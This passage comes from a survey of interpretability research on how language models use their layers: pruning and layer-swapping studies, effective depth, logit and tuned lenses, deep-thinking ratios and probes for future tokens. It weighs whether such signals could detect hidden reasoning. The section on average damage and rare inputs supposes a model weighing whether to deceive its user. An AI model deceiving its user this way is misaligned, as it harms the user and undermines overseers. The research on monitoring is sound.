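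MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat as the number of removed layers grew, then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came with 45% to 55% of the layers removed in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen models. Next-token loss after healing instead rose slowly and steadily, with no jump where MMLU accuracy dropped.

Gromov and colleagues also tried removing the deepest layers, except the last one. The model performed poorly at first, but after healing it nearly matched the results of the more careful method. The healed results therefore show how well the remaining layers can learn to compensate for the removed ones, and are weaker evidence of what the removed layers did.

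### Deleting and swapping one layer at a time

Removing a single layer gives a cleaner test because the model needs no repair afterward. In an early experiment of this kind, Belrose and colleagues found that only the first layer was crucial and that deleting any other barely raised perplexity.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, added a second test, swapping two neighbouring layers. They used GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and a million tokens of text. With no fine-tuning, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy after deletions and swaps. But interfering with the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers of the Pythia models. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that the order of some operations hardly matters.

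These percentages apply to single tokens, so even if 95% of the model's first choices stay the same, about 50 will change in a text of 1,000 tokens. Many of those changes may be harmless differences in wording, but one wrong digit can make the result of a calculation wrong.

Lad and colleagues suspect that the robustness comes from the residual stream. Because each layer can pass information directly to any later one, the model contains many short paths from input to output, and deleting one layer cuts only some of them. They also propose that models process text in four overlapping stages:

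1. In the first layers, attention concentrates on nearby tokens and joins fragments into words and names. 
2. Up to about halfway, the model builds features of the text, such as facts about the people it mentions. The logit lens shows little progress towards a prediction.
3. In the second half, many neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens jointly turn those features into a prediction. Losing one layer removes only some of their votes.
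4. In the last few layers, neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens become more common than those that raise it, and they adjust the final distribution.

The evidence for the stages is suggestive, and Lad and colleagues call it tentative. If the account is right, prediction error will depend heavily on depth, whatever the text is about. The logit lens will do badly in the first half because the model has not yet turned its features into predictions of words, and a predictor that stops near the end will miss the final adjustment. Errors at different depths therefore can't be compared directly, even when the model is doing nothing unusual.

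### Which abilities break first

Removing layers generally harms multi-step mathematics before it harms factual question answering. In Gromov and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 70B, accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K fell with any amount of pruning, while accuracy on MMLU stayed flat until nearly half the layers were gone. They concluded that shallow layers probably store much of the model's knowledge and that deeper layers matter more for reasoning.

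But the two benchmarks also differ in format. MMLU questions are multiple choice with four options, while GSM8K problems require a written solution. If a solution contains 100 tokens that must all be right, and a pruned model gets each one right 99% of the time, it will solve only about 37% of the problems, even if pruning affects reasoning no more than it affects other abilities.

Two experiments help to separate these explanations. Gromov and colleagues made the pruned model write a chain of thought before answering MMLU questions, and its accuracy again stayed flat over a wide range of pruning. So writing many tokens does not in itself cause early failure. The test is a little weak, because the intact model scored only about 43% in this format, compared with 69% when it answered directly.

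Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite check in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They gave 200 small sums, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", to Llama 3.1 8B and looked only at the first token of its answer. Deleting single layers near the middle of the stack sharply reduced accuracy, even though the model answered without writing down intermediate results such as the 12. That makes this the most relevant pruning result for hidden reasoning. However, the model may know some of these sums by heart, so the test doesn't prove that the deleted layers were working through two steps.

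Shrestha and colleagues also deleted single layers from Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and tested them on longer tasks. Some deletions caused steep drops in mathematics and programming, while summarisation stayed mostly stable. Qwen and Llama still wrote largely fluent text after these deletions, so garbled or repetitive output could not explain their steep drops. Some failures were quite specific. Without layer 23, for example, Qwen often left brackets unclosed in its code.

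Retraining only partly restored the models' mathematical ability. After removing a quarter of the layers, Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned all the remaining weights on the original model's solutions to GSM8K training problems. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning, and Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. When fine-tuned on more general data, the pruned Llama recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that required it to write an answer.

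The measured effect of deleting layers also depends on how researchers score answers. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on the same MMLU questions in different formats. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer options, only deleting the earliest layers did much harm. When the model had to generate its answer, deleting middle and deep layers also did substantial harm. This seems to conflict with the flat chain-of-thought result from Gromov and colleagues, but they had fine-tuned their model after pruning, which may have restored its ability to write answers.

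Llama 3.1 8B depended almost entirely on its first few layers to look up the value for a given key. Deleting certain single layers of Qwen3 8B, such as 6, 23 or 35, substantially lowered its GSM8K score, by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases. Song and colleagues trace much of the effect at layer 35 to a few attention heads, which they call reasoning heads. That label seems premature, because layer 35 is the model's last, where damage can corrupt any kind of output. In their Llama results, mathematics also depended more on shallow and middle layers than on the deepest ones. The evidence that deleting layers can harm mathematical performance is therefore much stronger than the evidence that reasoning happens at any particular depth.

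### Why deep layers turn the state so little

The usual explanation for redundant deep layers is pre-normalisation, a design choice most current models share. Each layer rescales its input to a standard length before its attention and feed-forward parts process it, then adds the result to the unscaled stream. The stream gets longer as updates accumulate, but the size of a new update does not automatically grow with it. Men and colleagues use an earlier result to show that in an untrained network of this kind, the stream's length grows roughly with the square root of depth. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) applies a similar proof to Gromov and colleagues' findings on the 80-layer Llama 2.

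A simplified case shows the effect on block influence. Suppose every update has length 1 and is at right angles to all the earlier ones. After l updates the state has length √l, and the next update gives a cosine similarity of √(l / (l + 1)). The block influence is about 0.11 after 4 updates and 0.012 after 40. The deep layer therefore scores about nine times lower than the early one, even though their updates are the same size.

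The deeper a layer is, the closer it is to the identity map, the function that returns its input unchanged. Sun and colleagues (2025) named this the "curse of depth", according to *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026). But the read-out acts on the sum of all the layers' updates, so an early update and a late one of the same size count equally in that sum. The early update has more influence overall because more layers can respond to it.

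Men and colleagues' proof covers only random weights, but they also observed high similarity between deep states in trained models. Lad and colleagues found that feed-forward outputs grow with depth and peak in the last layers, so trained models partly offset the drift.

Attention offers a further explanation. An attention head's weights must sum to one even when no token is useful, and many heads put most of their weight on the marker at the start of the text. According to *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), such heads are concentrated in deeper layers, and removing them barely changes accuracy. But a head that puts most of its weight on the marker for almost all text could still retrieve important information in rare cases.

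### What counts as redundant depends on the comparison

Gahtan and colleagues asked how alike the states in a model should be if every layer contributes something new. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same set of texts, ignoring rotation and overall scale. If ρ(k) is the average similarity of layers k apart, their effective depth is

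D = L / ( 1 + 2 × sum over k from 1 to L−1 of (1 − k/L) × ρ(k) )

This measure equals L, the number of layers, if the states at different layers are unrelated, and 1 if they are all the same. For large models with 32 to 64 layers, the measured values were between 1.15 and 2.30, which could suggest that nearly all of those layers are wasted.

In a baseline where every layer adds an update unrelated to all the others, effective depth is 2L / (L + 1), where L is the number of layers. This is always below 2, and for a model with 32 layers it is 1.94. The states look alike because each one contains all the earlier updates. The state after layer 32, for example, still contains everything the first 16 layers added. Most of the apparent redundancy therefore follows from adding up updates in a residual stream.

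Fifteen of the sixteen models scored below this baseline, by 21% to 44%, so some redundancy remains to be explained. Gahtan and colleagues found that it came mainly from layers making correlated updates. These layers may be repeating one another's work or refining the same answer in successive steps. Effective depth can't distinguish the two, and the researchers warn against using it to decide which layers to remove.

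Block influence is also an unreliable guide to how much damage removing a layer will do. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used it to choose 7 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers for removal, which raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 6.2 to 63.4. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) removed the same number of layers from the same model, but chose them one by one by measuring the effect on perplexity. The resulting perplexity on the same kind of text was 13.1, so much of the damage in the first case came from choosing the wrong layers.

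Which layers look removable also depends on what researchers try to preserve. Kim and colleagues pruned three models, each with about 8 billion parameters. They mostly removed a continuous run of middle-to-late layers when the goal was to preserve perplexity on web text, but removed layers scattered through the stack when it was to preserve the model's preference for correct answers to common-sense questions. Under the simplest selection method, removing 7 layers from Qwen3 8B raised its average perplexity from 15.6 to 25.4 with the perplexity goal and to more than 7,000 with the question-answering goal. The experiment changed the text and the objective together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Perplexity was also a poor guide to accuracy on reasoning benchmarks, although each correlation is based on only seven pruned models.

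Yun and colleagues found that similar states tend to lie close together in Llama, OLMo and Mistral models but are spread over much of the depth in Qwen models. In *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026) studied networks that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from images. They found that most of the removable layers come early, whereas in language models they usually come late.

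Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, argue that redundancy is rarely local. Across 13 language models, they counted 3.6 to 15.9 times as many highly similar pairs among non-adjacent layers as among adjacent ones. But there are also many more non-adjacent pairs to count. Qwen3 4B has 36 layers, which make 35 adjacent pairs and 595 non-adjacent ones. Adjacent layers were still much more alike, with 32 of their pairs (91%) highly similar, compared with 114 of the non-adjacent pairs (19%). The paper's practical result is stronger. Usama and Jung grouped similar layers whether or not they were adjacent, kept one from each group and fine-tuned the resulting half-depth models. On 12 of the 13 models, this gave lower perplexity than block-influence pruning.

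*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) distinguishes four tests of whether layers are interchangeable: copying one layer's weights over another's, making two layers trade places, deleting a layer, and averaging the weights of two layers. Layers can pass one test and fail another. If two layers do different jobs that work in either order, for example, they can trade places but neither can replace the other. In Qwen3 8B, deleting layers chosen by the copying test did several times more damage than deleting layers chosen by the trading test. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two tests worked equally well for choosing which layers to delete.

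### Average damage and rare inputs

These results are all averages, which can hide a layer that matters a great deal on a few inputs. Suppose deleting a layer adds 5 nats of loss at one token in 10,000 and has no effect anywhere else. The average loss rises by only 0.0005 nats, which would raise a perplexity of 8.000 to 8.004, too small a change for any pruning study to count the layer as important. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that their averages may hide effects on particular kinds of token.

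Garcia's measurements on GPT-2 Medium show a mild version of this. Of all 276 pairs of layers, the fifth and sixth were the easiest to substitute for each other, with an average KL divergence of 0.036 nats from the intact model's output. But on the worst of 100 prompts, the divergence was 0.25 nats, about seven times the average. Garcia attributes such extremes to prompts with unusual distributions of tokens. Ranking the pairs by their worst case gave much the same order as ranking them by their average, so the averages are informative about these 100 prompts, but a sample that small is unlikely to include a situation that arises once in 10,000.

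Overseers care most about situations like that, such as a model weighing whether to deceive its user, which may almost never occur in web text or on a school mathematics test. A layer that can be removed with little effect on average may still be essential in those situations. Prediction error could in principle help detect them, because a predictor trained on ordinary text would learn to mostly ignore such a layer, and its error would jump when the layer started to matter. But Garcia's worst prompts stood out for their unusual tokens, and harmless text with similar tokens could produce the same jump.

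## Whether harder problems use more layers

If the computation in late layers is deliberation, a model should need more layers for hard problems than for easy ones. Within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a model that works step by step without writing the steps out has to do later steps in later layers, and problems with more steps should need more layers.

More exactly, according to *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026), depth helps only when one layer's result changes what the next layer retrieves. In the earlier question about the author of *Frankenstein*, a model working step by step would have to identify Mary Shelley before it could retrieve her birth year. But according to *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), it is unclear whether models break such questions into single steps or encode the combined relation, here "birth year of the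 author of", as one. If they encode it as one, a question with more steps need not use more layers.

The steps of a problem sometimes appear in order across a model's layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) applied the logit lens to a model answering two-step questions. The lens gave the intermediate answer a high probability by layer 5, and the probability of the final answer started to rise only after that layer. It is harder to tell whether large models generally do this, and whether they use more layers when a problem has more steps.

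### Skipping layers on mathematics problems

The main case against comes from Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They worked mostly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and with school mathematics problems from GSM8K, because earlier studies had found that mathematics suffers most when layers are missing. They ran each prompt normally, ran it again with one layer skipped, and measured how much this changed the update from each later layer l:

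change in layer l = |u_l − u'_l| / |u_l|

Here u_l is what layer l adds to the residual stream in the normal run, and u'_l is what it adds when the earlier layer is skipped. A value near 0 means that layer l does not build on the skipped layer. Csordás and colleagues kept the largest change over all tokens and prompts instead of the average, in case deep computations are rare. This avoids the averaging problem in the pruning studies, but Csordás and colleagues used only ten problems, which can't contain many rare cases.

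Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half affected the output probabilities about as much, but had much less effect on later layers. So the late layers contribute to the output but work largely independently of one another.

In a second version, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half barely affected those tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the current token and does not compute intermediate results for later use.

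If that is right, a predictor that stops at layer 40 and gets the output wrong has mostly missed adjustments to one token's probabilities. This weakens the case that late prediction error is a sign of deliberation, but it is little evidence about hidden reasoning in the first 40 layers, where a lot of reasoning could still happen.

Qwen3 32B is an exception to this pattern. Its early layers hardly built on one another's results from earlier tokens, and the model combined information from those tokens only from about layer 40 onward. Its late layers still had little effect on future tokens.

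### Problems with more steps

Csordás and colleagues tested when a model stops using each part of a problem. One token at a time, they replaced the token's state after a given layer with an average state and checked whether the answer's probabilities changed. If a model works through a sum in order, the numbers for the last step should still matter at layers where the numbers for the first step no longer do. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens in an arithmetic problem mattered about equally until the middle of the model, and none mattered much after that. The result for a two-step factual question was less clear, but the second half of the model again seemed to make little use of the question.

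They also summarised each problem in a depth score:

d = sum of (l × e_l) / sum of e_l

where e_l measures how much skipping layer l affects later tokens. In a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 20/10 = 2. If the effects were 1, 2, 3 and 4, it would be 3. Csordás and colleagues calculated the score for competition mathematics problems at different difficulty levels and for factual questions with different numbers of steps, using 20 examples at each level. It did not rise with difficulty or with the number of steps.

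Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, similarly found that the share of its layers a model effectively used stayed roughly constant as models got larger and as tasks got harder. Models trained to write long chains of thought used no larger a share than others.

This evidence has a gap because both studies averaged over the tokens of an answer, which on mathematics problems includes written working. A harder problem may need 30 lines of working instead of 5, with each line about as easy to produce. The depth score would stay flat because the extra work went into the text. Csordás and colleagues describe chain of thought as a way to move step-by-step computation out of the layers. That would be reassuring for overseers, but it leaves open whether harder problems use more layers when the model doesn't write the steps down.

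Transformers can probably learn to use more layers for harder problems. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of a calculation used deeper layers. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a design that applies the same layers repeatedly, and in models trained to predict only the answers, not the questions. Perhaps ordinary models spend many layers on matching the probabilities of text that can't be predicted with confidence. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same arithmetic made only a marginal difference. The comparison of trained models is suggestive at best, because it rests on four examples that the researchers inspected by eye.

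### Mapping a shallow model onto a deeper one

Another way to find out what extra layers do is to compare a deep model with a shallow one. Csordás and colleagues did this with two models that share a vocabulary, Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen 2.5 14B with 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the large model's state from the small model's state on the same text. There were 1,344 maps, and the whole experiment took 80 days of GPU time. They scored each map by its relative error, which is the length of the difference between the predicted and true states divided by the length of the true state.

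Each layer of the small model best predicted the layer at the same relative depth in the large one. For example, the layer halfway up the small model best predicted the layer halfway up the large one. If the large model used its additional layers for new kinds of computation, some of its states should have been hard to predict from any layer of the small model. Csordás and colleagues infer that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more, smaller steps.

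The diagonal is good evidence that the two models do similar things in a similar order. It is weaker evidence that the large model does nothing new, because relative error, like block influence, can miss a small update that changes the answer. The result also comes from a single pair of models, and Csordás and colleagues say it needs checking on others.

In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained a tuned lens on each of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and compared the directions the lens relied on at neighbouring layers. These directions changed unevenly across the layers, quickly at first, then slowly, then quickly again. On average, the three phases took up about 20%, 59% and 21% of the layers.

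Nearly all the additional layers in deeper models were in the middle phase. For each extra layer in a Qwen model, the middle phase grew by 0.89 layers and the final phase did not grow. If the deeper models had stretched the same process, all three phases would have grown in proportion. Lombardo and colleagues describe the middle phase as narrowing down a set of candidate tokens. That could involve reasoning, but it could equally be a long series of small adjustments, as Csordás and colleagues would expect.

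### Early guesses and later revisions

Some evidence that models use more layers for harder problems comes from predictions of single tokens. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) cut Wikipedia passages at random points and used the tuned lens to read the top prediction for the next token after every layer of GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

In the earliest layers, the lens mostly gave very common tokens. After the first layer of Pythia, more than 75% of the lens's top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens in Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of those early guesses of common tokens changed by the last layer, and early guesses of rare tokens almost always did. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

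In Pythia and Llama 3, which both have 32 layers, the model's eventual choice first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the", and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Factual answers showed a similar pattern. In a three-token answer such as "New York City", "York" is easy to guess once the text contains "New". When Pythia gave such answers correctly, the first token reached the top rank around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

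These differences may not reflect how much computation each word needs. As in Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens may give common words in early layers by default, and so be right whenever the next word is "the". To test for this bias, Gupta and colleagues trained a lens with the influence of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still its second most common prediction in early layers. This makes a simple training artefact less likely. But the untrained logit lens mostly gives rare tokens at the same layers, so it is hard to say that the model itself is guessing common words.

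Their multiple-choice experiment avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on a lens. They took the state at the answer position while Pythia was judging whether a review was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an exam question with options A to D. When they inserted it at an early layer, the model still answered with one of the four letters. From around the middle layers onward, the model answered "positive" or "negative" instead. So the model first determines what kind of answer it needs, and chooses among the options late. Choosing correctly may take reasoning or only recall.

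In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues report that answers of several tokens took more layers than answers of one token when the models got a fact right, but not when they got it wrong. They suggest that recalling a wrong fact takes less effort. Whether or not that is the cause, how late an answer appears depends on whether it is correct as well as on how hard the question is.

### Family stories with two to ten steps

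In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) designed a test that let them control difficulty and kept the model from writing out its working. Each prompt is a short story about a family, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth." It ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the model must complete the sentence with a one-token relationship. The stories have 2 to 10 steps and no irrelevant details, with 100 stories at each length. The researchers tested GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models with up to 14 billion parameters.

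In most of the smaller models, the logit lens showed accuracy starting to rise at the same layer whatever the length of the story, and accuracy was poor throughout. In four of the largest models (Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), accuracy started to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. This is direct evidence that some models need more layers when there are more steps. But the models were also less accurate on long stories, so the later rise may partly reflect worse answers rather than longer computation.

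Curth and colleagues studied how information moved between tokens by changing one relationship in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", which changed the model's answer. They then restored the original state at one token and one layer. If restoring it at the changed word brought back the original answer, the information from that word was still mostly there. Getting the original answer back by restoring the last token meant the information had already reached that token.

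In longer stories, information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer. It also reached the last token earlier in stories about siblings only, but not in stories with more varied relationships. So the model adjusts to harder problems at least partly by starting at an earlier layer, which a method that records only when the final prediction settles would miss.

Curth and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task in two ways. When they updated all the weights, answers to longer stories appeared at later layers, especially in the larger models. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories of 11 to 15 steps, longer than any in training. When the researchers trained only small additions to the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and handled the longer stories well, but answers appeared at about the same layer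 for all lengths. With both methods, the models used more layers to move information between tokens when the story was longer.

Transformers can learn to use more layers for problems that take more steps, but in models that still work as general language models, the effect is weaker and shows up mainly in how information moves. These results don't clearly contradict the earlier findings. Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues missed the effect by defining difficulty loosely and averaging over many tokens.

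Methods that treat late change as a sign of reasoning may mislead. On the 10-step stories, Phi-4-Reasoning had the right answer as its top prediction up to 50% of the time in the middle layers, but only 10% of the time at the last layer, where the top token was often a blank line to fill in. The researchers attribute this partly to the model's training on a different prompt format. The large late change made the output worse, probably for reasons unrelated to the family relationships in the stories.

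### The deep-thinking ratio

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole response by counting the tokens whose predictions settle in late layers. A token's settling depth is the first layer at which the intermediate prediction comes close to the final one.

For every layer l, the method uses the logit lens to get a distribution p_l. It compares this with the final distribution p_L using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

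D_l = H( (p_L + p_l) / 2 ) − ½ H(p_L) − ½ H(p_l)

H is entropy, which is minus the sum of p_i × log p_i over all tokens and measures how spread out a distribution is. Unlike KL divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and has a maximum, which is 1 bit. The settling depth c is then

c = the first layer l at which D_l ≤ 0.5

A token counts as a deep-thinking token if c is at least 0.85 × L, rounded up, where L is the number of layers. The deep-thinking ratio is the fraction of tokens in the response that are deep-thinking tokens.

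GPT-OSS-120B has 36 layers. Since 0.85 × 36 = 30.6, a token counts if it settles at layer 31 or later. For example, a token would count if its divergence stayed at or above 0.6 through layer 30 and then fell to 0.4 at layer 31. A token whose divergence reached 0.45 at layer 20 would not count. If 150 of the 1,000 tokens in a response count, the ratio is 15%.

In the example Chen and colleagues plot, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while the tokens after "+" and "=" and the answer, "13", settled late. The answer settled earlier when the model repeated it, as one would expect if the model was copying it from its own text.

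They tested the deep-thinking ratio on three sets of competition math problems and one set of graduate-level science questions. They used eight model variants: two sizes of GPT-OSS at three reasoning levels each, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. For each variant and benchmark, they sampled 25 responses per question, sorted the responses into five equal bins by ratio, and measured the correlation between the ratio and accuracy across the bins.

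The average correlation over the 32 combinations was 0.687. Response length averaged −0.594, so longer responses tended to be wrong more often. The best of the confidence measures, self-certainty, averaged 0.605. Self-certainty is higher when the model's final probabilities are further from uniform.

### How far to trust the correlations

A correlation across five bins provides little information about individual responses. If accuracy rose in equal steps from 60% in the lowest bin to 64% in the highest, the correlation could be perfect, yet the ratio would be almost useless for judging any one response. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the average correlation is well below that. The consistency across combinations is more persuasive, since 30 of the 32 correlations are positive.

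The exceptions are correlations of −0.192 for GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning and −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, both on the 2024 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Preferring shorter responses does nearly as well overall, with a positive correlation in 29 of the 32 combinations and a stronger one than the deep-thinking ratio in 12. Chen and colleagues object that shortness is a statistical regularity, not a measure of computation, which is fair, but response length is still a demanding baseline.

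The ratio also depends on response length, because its denominator is the total number of tokens. Chen and colleagues show two responses from GPT-OSS-120B to the same AIME problem. The wrong one has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, and the correct one has 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%. The wrong response therefore has about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens, over five times as many as the correct one's 710, despite its lower ratio.

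A link with accuracy is also different from a link with difficulty. The bins appear to mix responses to different questions. If harder questions made more tokens settle late, the bins with high ratios would contain more responses to hard questions and should have lower accuracy, not higher. So the positive correlation, if anything, counts against the idea that harder problems use more layers. (Other measures of effort disagree about whether correct responses involve more computation, as a later section explains.)

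Results across reasoning levels show the same pattern. When Chen and colleagues set GPT-OSS-120B to a higher reasoning level, its accuracy rose and its deep-thinking ratio fell. They suggest that the model spreads its work over more tokens, so each token needs less revision across layers. They caution against comparing the ratio across models or settings.

The ratio seems useful for choosing between responses to the same question, where difficulty can't explain the result. Chen and colleagues sampled 48 responses per question, kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote. On the 2025 AIME problems, GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning scored 94.7%, versus 92.7% for a vote among all 48, and used about half as many tokens. They calculated the ratio from only the first 50 tokens of each response, which worked as well as using the whole response. The ratio early in a response is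 therefore related to the response's quality, but 50 tokens is barely the start of a solution, so the ratio can't be measuring deliberation that comes later.

Several choices in the method affect which tokens count, including the loose threshold of 0.5. Suppose only two tokens are possible, the final layer gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a middle layer gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.28 bits, so the method treats the prediction as settled even though the middle layer strongly favours the other token.

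The method also records only the first time the divergence falls below the threshold. If the divergence falls to 0.45 at layer 20, rises to 0.8 at layer 25 and doesn't fall below 0.5 again until layer 33, the settling depth is still 20. The token isn't counted as settling late, even though the prediction changed substantially and changed back. The ratio would therefore miss cases where a model revises an early answer, which is a natural example of deliberation.

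The choice of divergence matters even more. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with KL divergence for GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning. The correlation fell from 0.869 to −0.698 on the 2025 AIME problems and from 0.895 to 0.409 on another competition. They attribute this to KL divergence being numerically unstable when early predictions are spread over many tokens. Even if they are right, a signal that can reverse when researchers change the divergence is not yet a dependable measure of thinking.

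The untuned read-out can also misread middle layers. In Lombardo and colleagues' two 32-billion-parameter models, a trained lens's top prediction matched the model's final token about 20% of the time from the first layer, while the logit lens's almost never did until the last phase. This may be less of a problem for GPT-OSS models, since Wei and colleagues found that the smaller one's scores resemble the final ones from early on. Six of the eight variants are GPT-OSS models, so the average may not apply to other models. A fixed cut-off of 15% is also a problem if the final phase takes the same number of layers however deep the model is, as in the Qwen2.5 models, because the last 15% is 6 layers in a 36-layer model and 10 in a 64-layer one.

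Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, fixed the problem of the first crossing by counting a token as settled only when its divergence stays below 0.5 at every later layer. They applied this measure to three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses and found that it flagged too many tokens to be informative by itself.

Yauw and colleagues combined it with a second method, which picks out tokens whose final states are unusually closely related to the correct answer. Across the models and subjects where the second method found enough tokens, 63% to 94% of those tokens also settled late. They conclude that the tokens most important for reasoning take more computation. But if most tokens settle late, most of any group will too, so the overlap means little unless we know how often ordinary tokens settle late. On average, the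 second method picked out at most 10% of the late-settling tokens.

How much the state changes between layers is not a good guide to correctness either. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured the average size of this change in five reasoning models on 500 competition mathematics problems. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random correct response above a random wrong one, was between 0.41 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. Ranking shorter responses higher scored between 0.63 and 0.78. Their own measure is based on how much the state changes from one token to the next, with most weight given to the layers that change it most. It scored between 0.60 and 0.78, about the same as length. In Qwen3 4B, the only model they tested this on, it still separated correct from wrong responses of similar length.

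## What a model's state reveals about the tokens to come

The predictors described so far mostly use the state at one position in the text to predict what higher layers will compute at that position. A predictor can also use that state to predict tokens the model has not written yet. This bears more directly on planning, since a plan concerns what comes later.

### Guessing the token after next

GPT-J-6B, a model with 28 layers, continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, asked whether its state at "in" already contains "York" as well as "New". They first trained linear maps, like those of the tuned lens, to predict the last-layer state one to three positions further on. (Developers can also train a model with extra output heads that guess several tokens ahead, which the next section covers.)

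Another method, transplanting the state into a different prompt, worked better. The researchers ran GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and overwrote the state at its last token with the state from "in" at the same layer. If the model then writes "New York City", the information must have come from the transplanted state. The best version replaced the unrelated prompt with ten trained vectors. It predicted the token after next correctly more than 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a guess based on word-pair statistics. It worked best on states from the middle layers, whereas predictions of the immediate next token were best at the last layer.

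The 48% figure somewhat overstates how much the state reveals about later tokens. Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token of the text correctly, which favours easy text. The transplant method also receives the tokens in between, so it already has "New" when it predicts "York". The linear maps receive only the state, and at layer 14 they were right about a quarter of the time for most kinds of token.

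Accuracy also depended on GPT-J's confidence in its next token, ranging from 26% when confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%. So this predictor fails mostly where the text could go in many directions, whether or not the model is reasoning.

Predictions from a model's state quickly get worse for tokens further ahead. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes on general text to predict the token a given number of positions later. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than guessing from word frequency. They used only 1,000 training passages, so more data might extend the range a little.

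### Computing ahead or leaving traces

A probe's correct prediction of a later token doesn't show that the model planned that token. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but the task requires no planning.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why a model's states contain information about future tokens. In "pre-caching", the model computes something that doesn't help with the next token but will help later. In "breadcrumbs", it computes only what the next token needs, and the same information is also useful at later positions. For example, when a model is writing a recipe, recognising the text as a recipe helps with the next word and every word after it, so this information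 is a breadcrumb. If the model adds up the cooking times while it is still listing ingredients, so that it can state the total later, it is pre-caching.

Ordinary training encourages both. When the model predicts a token badly, training adjusts the computation at that position and, through attention, at the earlier positions that fed into it. Wu and colleagues use "myopic" training, in which later positions can still read earlier states, but errors at later positions don't change how the model computes those states. A myopic model can still leave breadcrumbs, but its training doesn't reward pre-caching. The difference in loss between a normal model and a myopic one therefore measures how much pre-caching helps.

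They first tried this on an artificial task that rewards preparation. Each position n receives a random number x_n. Sometimes the correct output is just x_n, and sometimes it is

y_n = sin(10 · x_(n−1)) + sin(10 · x_(n−2)) + … + sin(10 · x_(n−10))

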